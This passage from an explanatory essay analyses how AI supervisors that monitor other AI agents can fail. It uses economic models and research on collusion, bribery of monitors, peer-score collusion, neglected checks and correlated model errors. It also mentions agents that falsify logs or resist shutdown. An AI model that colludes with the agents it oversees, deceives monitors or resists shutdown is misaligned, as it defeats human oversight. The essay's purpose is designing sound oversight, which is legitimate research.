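The chain can also end in a check simple enough to need no supervisor of its own, such as a short program that compares the supervisor's reports with the list of plants. The principal still has to protect the list and the program from the agents. It also has to want to know the result, and a delivery company that profits from fast robots may not want to know.

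### Whether incentives work on AI agents

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that pay and penalties will govern AI agents the way they govern people. People respond to these incentives because they want money and freedom, but an AI agent may not want either. Giving it these desires could backfire, because an agent that values its own resources may put them before its user's, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down. Kolt also argues that AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence, which better incentives don't fix.

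The objection is strongest against paying a supervisor so that it values its post, because this would create the motive Kolt warns about. It is weaker against planted violations and rewards for catching violations, which only have to make careful checking more likely in training and don't require the supervisor to want anything outside its task. The economic models are limited here, because a new penalty has no direct effect on the supervisor once training stops and its weights are fixed. Telling the supervisor about the penalty might change its behaviour, but only if earlier training has made it respond to such warnings.

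A supervisor that finds only 60% of the planted problems may be neglecting its job, or it may be unable to recognise the rest. To help tell which, the company could double the reward for each catch, continue the training and see whether the rate improves. If it doesn't, the supervisor probably needs better tools or a stronger model, although it may not have discovered a better way of checking during training.

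Agarwal and colleagues provide some evidence that rewards can work on a pair of language models. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to solve programming problems and another to audit the answers. To keep the auditor from neglecting its job as the solver improved, they changed the rewards during training. The system trains both models for a while on one set of rewards, freezes them, and measures how well they serve the principal. A third component uses the result to choose the next set.

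The method reduced made-up or false answers by 52% compared with the best alternative tested. On another programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the reduction was 32% compared with a fixed reward for right and wrong answers. When only the solver was trained, it learned to decline almost every problem. These results concern the solver's errors, so they show that the whole arrangement can work but are weaker evidence about whether the auditor stayed diligent.

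Kolt calls the use of AI agents to monitor other AI agents promising but potentially perilous, partly because people who trust the monitors may delegate more, which would make a failure more harmful.

### Separation and rotation

Idowu and colleagues review the methods that governments and firms use against collusion among people and propose a version of each for AI agents. Their overseer agents have no stake in the workers' reward and learn only to find suspicious coordination. This removes one reason to side with the workers, but Tirole's engineer had no stake in the number of faults either, and a small secret payment was enough to buy a false report. An overseer with a fixed reward also has no reason to make an effort, so it still needs a reward for looking, such as one based on how many planted cases it catches.

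They also propose separating oversight from operation, so that the team that trains agents for performance doesn't control the thresholds for detecting collusion or the triggers for penalties. Otherwise, a manager at the delivery company whose bonus depended on fast deliveries could raise the supervisor's intervention cost until it let fast robots over crowded crossings, even if no one had bribed it.

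Rotation counters deals that depend on repeated meetings. Tirole argues that long relationships help supervisors and workers collude, and suggests that this is why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Suppose a robot sometimes damages a parcel by accident and loses 8 when the supervisor reports it. If the supervisor stays silent, it gives up a reward of 4 for catching the damage. The robot later returns the favour, losing 5 to do something worth 5 to the supervisor.

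Once the supervisor has stayed silent, the robot could save 5 by not returning the favour, but it would lose the deal, which is worth 8 − 5 = 3 at each later meeting. If the chance of another such meeting is always δ, the future deals are worth 3δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 5 only if δ is 62.5% or more. With ten supervisors assigned at random, δ is at most 10%, so the robot would not return the favour. A supervisor that expected this would report the damage.

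This works only if the supervisors differ. If all ten are copies of the same model, a robot may learn to return favours to any of them, and each copy may learn to rely on that. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating model versions and oversight configurations as well as partners. But a new supervisor may do worse at first, as DESTA's supervisor would with an unfamiliar worker.

Another of their proposals borrows from cartel law, which gives immunity to the first member that confesses. A worker could likewise receive a bounty for reporting a supervisor that took a bribe. If the bounty is too large, agents could collude and then take turns reporting each other to collect it. Suppose a worker and a supervisor gain 6 in total from a deal and keep it after one reports the other. With a bounty of 4, the penalty for the reported agent has to exceed 10 for the pair to lose overall. The principal would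 also have to verify reports, since an agent could falsely accuse a rival or a supervisor that was doing its job.

Idowu and colleagues describe their work as mainly conceptual, but they cite experiments on two of the measures. In a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues, pricing agents that used Q-learning lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty increased and almost disappeared when it was high. In a 2025 study of pricing by language models, Keppo and colleagues found less collusion when there were more agents and when the agents used different algorithms. Both experiments concern collusion among sellers, not between a worker and its supervisor. Idowu and colleagues support separating oversight from operation and rotating supervisors with arguments and human precedents, but cite no experiments with AI agents on either measure.

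## Several supervisors with different interests

Rotation changes which supervisor handles a case. A principal can also assign several supervisors with different biases or rewards to the same case, hoping that they will correct or expose one another. The alternative is to put the same effort into improving one supervisor. Extra supervisors help most when they make different mistakes and each has its own incentive to investigate, but a principal can't assume that either condition holds.

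### Competition between biased advisers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who has to choose an action and can consult several AI advisers that know things she doesn't. Each adviser has its own preferences about what she does, and none needs to share her goals. The result depends on one condition, that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs comes close to the user's payoff. Formally, there must be non-negative weights αᵢ that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and every state of the world y,

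|α₁U₁(a, y) + … + αₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε,

where Uᵢ is adviser i's payoff, u is the user's payoff, and ε measures how far the average is from a perfect match.

The main example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A is right for 60% of patients and drug B for the rest. The doctor can't tell which drug a patient needs, but each drug's maker runs an adviser that can. An adviser gets 1 if the patient receives the right drug, plus 0.8 if it is the maker's own drug or minus 0.8 if it is the rival's. The two sponsorship terms cancel, so the average of the advisers' payoffs equals the doctor's payoff and ε is 0.

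If the doctor can consult only maker A's adviser, that adviser recommends drug A to everyone, and 40% of patients get the wrong drug. This is no longer an equilibrium once the doctor can also consult maker B's adviser. While every patient gets drug A, B's adviser receives 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average. If it told the truth about every patient, the doctor would follow its advice, and it would receive 1 + 0.8 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.84. The two advisers' payoffs always add up to twice the share of patients who get the right drug, so if that share is below 100%, at least one adviser gains by switching to full honesty. Every patient therefore gets the right drug in every equilibrium.

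The general proof works the same way. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching to the advice that a perfectly aligned adviser would give, so the weighted average of their gains can't be positive. The weighted average of the advisers' payoffs is within ε of the user's payoff both before and after the switch, so the user is at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned adviser. Collina and colleagues prove this for a user who tests the advisers and then relies on the best one. They also prove it for a user who consults all of them, provided her decision doesn't depend on which adviser gives the aligned advice. She doesn't need to know the weights in either case.

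The condition depends more on the direction of the biases than on their size. If two supervisors have the payoffs from the speed model, and one prefers a speed 1 km/h too fast (w = 0.1) and the other 1 km/h too slow (w = −0.1), their average payoff is −(a − θ)² − 0.01, which differs from the company's only by a constant. Biases of 0.1 and −0.3 also satisfy the condition exactly, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Biases of 0.05 and 0.1 do not, even though both supervisors' preferred speeds are close to the company's.

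To test whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues had one language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its ratings as the user's preferences. The same model, given 100 rewordings of the prompt, served as the advisers. The best weighted average of the advisers' ratings had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser. When the target was average human ratings of films, the reduction was about 71%, although a plain average did worse than the best single adviser. Weighted combinations of nine language models also matched people's answers to opinion surveys better than any one model did. These tests measured average error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error, so they don't establish that the guarantee would be strong in practice.

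The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most games a second adviser greatly improved her result. But these advisers were perfect strategists, and the user knew how each one would advise her and drew the right conclusions. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that such equilibria are hard to compute and that real users are less rational.

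Besides opposed sponsors, the condition can be satisfied by many developers who aim at the user's goals and miss in random directions, so that their errors average out. With 10 actions, 10 states and payoffs between 0 and 1, the paper's formula requires 415 independently drawn advisers for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1, and the user could still lose 0.2 in payoff. If the developers all miss in the same direction, no number of advisers is enough.

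### Opposed supervisors that can both intervene

Advisers can only inform someone else's decision. If supervisors can impose limits themselves, their opposed biases can add up instead of cancelling. Suppose the supervisors with biases of 0.1 and −0.1 can each set the permitted speeds, and a robot has to obey both. An unbiased robot needs no correction, but the first supervisor sets it a minimum of 12 km/h and the second a maximum of 18 km/h. The first would let the fast robot go up to 19 km/h, but the robot must obey the second's stricter limit of 15 km/h.

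The company could instead let the two compete. Each would publish the limits it intends to set for each kind of robot, and the company would hire whichever did better in a trial. The proof for advisers carries over, because a supervisor that offered the company's ideal limits would win the job, and at least one of the two would gain by doing so if the current limits were any worse. The company's losses are:

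| | Unbiased robot | Fast robot |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor with a bias of 0.1 | 0.0027 | 0.0633 |
| Both supervisors set limits | 0.0053 | 0.0687 |
| The supervisors compete and the company hires one | 0 | 0.0540 |

Adding a second supervisor therefore makes the company worse off if both can restrict the robot and better off if they compete for the job. The company would still benefit from the competition if the two supervisors made a secret deal, because their combined payoff is highest when the company's is. But the company has to learn the right speed for each street at some point, or it can't tell from the trial which supervisor serves it better.

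### Splitting one supervisor's job

A principal can also prevent clashes by giving each supervisor a different part of the job. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that governments can use such a division to guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, because a regulator with only some of the powers can offer the industry less in return for favors.

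Suppose a robot's shortcut across the square leaves a trace in both its speed log and its location log. The penalty is 8 and the catch reward is 4. If one supervisor reads both logs, the robot can bribe the supervisor to stay silent for just over 4, and the company would have to raise the catch reward above 8 to prevent this. If two supervisors read one log each and each gets 4 for its own report, the robot has to bribe both, which would cost it more than the penalty.

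The smaller catch reward also gives each supervisor less reason to invent violations, though an innocent robot now has two possible accusers. If only one log shows the shortcut, the robot needs to bribe only one supervisor and the split achieves nothing. If the company pays a single reward of 4 per shortcut and the two supervisors bargain together, perhaps because they are copies of one model, the robot can bribe both for just over 4.

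### Scoring supervisors against each other

When the principal can't check a report against the truth, it can compare the report with another supervisor's. In an example adapted from Bergemann and colleagues, two supervisors of robots each watch the same street through their own camera. The street is safe half of the time. When it is safe, both cameras show it as clear. When it is dangerous, exactly one camera, at random, shows the danger. The company wants both robots to go if the street is safe and both to stop if it isn't, but each supervisor gets a reward of 1 for letting its own robot through.

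A supervisor whose camera shows danger knows that the other camera shows a clear street. A supervisor whose camera shows a clear street believes there is a 2/3 chance that the other does too. The company therefore treats each report as a prediction about the other report and scores its accuracy:

| | Other reports clear | Other reports danger |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor reports clear | 7/9 | 1/9 |
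| Supervisor reports danger | 1 | −1 |

If the other supervisor is honest, a supervisor with a clear view expects a score of 5/9 if it reports truthfully and 1/3 if it lies. A supervisor that sees danger expects 1 if it reports truthfully and 7/9 if it lies. Lying therefore lowers the expected score by 2/9 in both cases. The rest of the reward subtracts the 1 that a supervisor gets for letting its robot through and imposes an infinite penalty for any action other than the one the two reports require.

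Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that if agents with different private information also have different beliefs about one another, a large enough score lets the principal obtain any behaviour the agents are capable of. They present this as a benchmark because the principal has to know what each kind of agent believes about the others. They also cite experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in which language models that had lost accuracy through training to deceive regained most of it after training on answers ranked by peer scores.

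Honesty isn't the only equilibrium in the camera example. If one supervisor always reports clear and the other always reports danger, neither gains by changing alone, and the robots stop on every street. Collusion is more dangerous, because two supervisors that always report clear score 14/9 between them on average, compared with 4/3 for two honest ones, and their robots drive down dangerous streets. Each could do better by breaking this agreement, so they would need some way to enforce it. A shared fault can cause the same problem without an agreement, since two honest supervisors both report a clear street and receive the same high score if neither camera picks up a danger.

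### Coupled rewards

Peer scoring works on reports, but another of Bergemann and colleagues' mechanisms works directly on actions, by making each agent's reward depend on how far its action is from the other's. Suppose two supervisors each set the speed of one robot on the same street. Both know the right speed θ, but the company doesn't. The company also doesn't know the supervisors' biases, b₁ and b₂, but it knows that b₂ = −2b₁, meaning the second supervisor's bias is always twice as large as the first's and in the opposite direction.

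Let D be the second robot's speed minus the first's, a₂ − a₁. For this relationship between the biases, the rewards are

r₁ = −D²/(3η) + D²/2

r₂ = −2D²/(3η) + D²/2,

where η is a small positive number that the company chooses. With η at 0.1 and biases of 0.1 and −0.2, the mechanism works as follows:

1. Each supervisor balances its preferred speed against the penalty for differing from the other. In equilibrium, D equals η × (b₂ − b₁), which is 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.03. The second robot drives 0.3 km/h slower than the first.
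2. Dividing D by η gives the gap between the biases, −0.3.
3. Since b₂ is −2b₁, the gap is −3b₁. A gap of −0.3 is possible only if b₁ is 0.1 and b₂ is −0.2.
4. The rewards are shaped so that, at this value of D, they cancel both biases except for a small remainder. The first robot drives 0.15 km/h too fast and the second 0.15 km/h too slow, instead of 1 km/h too fast and 2 km/h too slow.

The supervisors report nothing, and the company doesn't need to carry out steps 2 and 3 because the reward formulas already contain them. The company bases the rewards on D, which it can observe without knowing the right speed. A smaller η reduces the remaining error. An equally strong penalty on both supervisors would move the two robots towards the same wrong speed, 0.5 km/h too slow. The coupled rewards avoid this by penalizing the supervisor with the larger bias more strongly.

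The company needs to know how the two biases are related because it has only one number, D, with which to correct both. In the general version, the pair of biases must lie on a known curve that slopes downwards through zero, so that each gap matches exactly one pair. If the true biases are 0.4 and 0.1, the gap is still −0.3, so the supervisors receive the same corrections as before, and the robots end up 3.15 and 2.85 km/h too fast. The company's total loss is 0.180, slightly more than the 0.170 it would lose without coupled rewards. A bias that both supervisors share moves both speeds equally and leaves D unchanged, so the mechanism can't detect it. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how a principal should couple rewards when it doesn't know such a curve.

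### Leaving the check to someone else

A second supervisor can also make the first less careful. Suppose half of all planned trips contain a violation and a check always prevents the harm. A supervisor loses 1 point for each check it makes, and every supervisor loses 4 points if a violation gets through. A lone supervisor expects to lose 2 points on an unchecked trip but only 1 on a checked trip, so it checks them all.

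With two supervisors, a check is wasted if the other has also checked. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each checks half of the trips, so that skipping a check loses 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average, the same as checking. Both skip 25% of trips. The problem grows with the size of the group:

| Supervisors | Trips that each one checks | Violations that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
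| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

In another equilibrium, one supervisor checks everything and the others do nothing, which is safe but makes the others pointless. The company can avoid both outcomes by assigning each trip to a named supervisor or by rewarding each supervisor for what it finds, whether or not another finds it too. Planted violations work well here because the company can score each supervisor separately on the same ones.

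Rewarding each supervisor individually doesn't help much if the robots adapt. In the inspection game, adding a second supervisor with its own catch reward of 4 leaves the overall chance of detection at 25%. Each supervisor then checks about 13% of trips, and the robots take the shortcut as often as before.

### Whether supervisors make the same mistakes

Even if every supervisor checks for violations, a second check is useful only when it catches something the first missed. Suppose three supervisors each miss 20% of violations. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of violations. If they miss exactly the same violations, 20% still go undetected, even if the supervisors have different rewards and all try to catch every violation.

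False alarms matter too. If each supervisor would also wrongly stop 5% of safe trips, the results depend on how many must object before a robot stops:

| Rule for stopping a robot | Violations missed | Safe trips stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one objects, independent errors | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two object, independent errors | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three object, independent errors | 48.8% | 0.01% |
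| Any of these rules, identical errors | 20% | 5% |

Real supervisors will usually fall between these extremes. Suppose 10% of violations are invisible to all three supervisors, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest, so that each again misses 20% overall. Together they miss 10.1% of violations, and adding more supervisors like them cannot reduce this below 10%. A single improved supervisor that misses 8% would catch more violations than the whole group. The principal should therefore find out how much of the first supervisor's error a second would share before deciding whether to add a second or improve the first.

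### How far language models' errors overlap

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It is

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is about 0.42. The full measure also takes into account the probability that each model assigns to each option.

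Goel and colleagues used nine language models as judges of other models' answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. The correlation weakened but remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A supervisor that resembles its worker may therefore be too lenient even without a bribe.

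The same study grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared their mistakes with those of models from other developers. The mistakes were more similar among the more capable models. Goel and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend using a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong.

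| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 13% | 42% |

Using models from different companies reduced shared errors less than one might expect. On the HELM benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 points more often than an average pair. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, though there is no publicly known connection between them.

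This measure shows whether two models fail in the same way, but not how often they fail on the same question, which matters more for a supervisor that only has to notice a violation. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) offers some evidence of such shared failures. Out of more than 12,000 problems in a difficult test, all 37 models got the same 160 wrong. If each model had independently missed even 70% of the problems, the expected number missed by all 37 would have been about 0.02. Some of the 160 may have been extremely hard or had a faulty answer key, but a group of supervisors would all miss a hard violation in the same way.

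Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the exact figures are out of date. If the link between accuracy and similarity still holds, newer models' errors may overlap more. None of the three studies tested how well models catch another agent's violations, so a principal would have to measure overlap on its own task. It could, for example, plant violations and count how many all of its supervisors miss.

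Supervisors can also differ in what they see. Bisconti and colleagues call for diverse oversight signals, redundant paths of observation and separate authority for each supervisor, though they offer no experiments. At the delivery company, one supervisor could read the trip logs, another could watch street cameras, and a simple program could check the speed sensors. A robot that falsified its logs would mislead three language models reading them, but the speed sensors would still record its actual speed.

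### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a layered system, TAO, to make medical AI safer. It imitates a hospital, where a nurse refers difficult cases to a physician and the physician refers some of them to a specialist. A case passes through these stages:

1. A recruiter agent chooses which kinds of medical expertise the case needs.
2. A router agent assigns the recruited agents to three tiers and sends the case to a starting point.
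3. Each agent rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical, gives its confidence and reasons, and says whether to escalate. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case.
4. If any agent, or the tier as a whole, asks for escalation, the next tier can accept the case or return it with feedback.
5. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides.

TAO can also refer a case to a human clinician. It often did so when its agents were confident that the risk was high.

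The table compares TAO with other ways of using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first benchmark has its own scale, and scores on the others are percentages. Higher scores are better on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | One model | One model playing several roles | Majority vote | Best alternative tested | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | 4.42 | 4.49 | 4.12 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
| Red teaming | 48.5 | 57.9 | 54.4 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
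| SafetyBench | 90.8 | 87.0 | 85.2 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Medical triage | 53.2 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 62.0 |
| MM-Safety | 84.7 | 89.2 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 90.3 |

TAO scored highest on all five benchmarks, but some margins are small. Its 0.7-point lead on SafetyBench, for instance, is well within the reported variation of about 2 points. The majority vote did worse than a single model on three of the five, so adding agents doesn't by itself improve safety.

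The researchers also changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The adaptive tiers improved safety by more than 3.2% compared with putting all the agents in a single fixed tier. Removing the first tier worsened results the most, and assigning the stronger models to the lower tiers improved results by more than 2%. This is probably because the higher tiers depend on the first to pass cases up. If the first tier wrongly approves 20% of dangerous cases, those cases never reach the higher tiers, however accurate those tiers are.

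TAO's nurse, physician and specialist are language models prompted to play different roles, but they don't have different interests, because none has a reward of its own that could conflict with another's. In the comparison above, they also shared one underlying model and probably many of its blind spots. The results therefore support layered review with escalation, but they don't show whether opposed biases cancel or whether supervisors with separate rewards would collude. In a separate triage study, Kim, Jeong and colleagues added feedback from human clinicians, and TAO's accuracy rose from 40% to 60%. Clinicians probably make different mistakes from the model, which may explain part of that gain.
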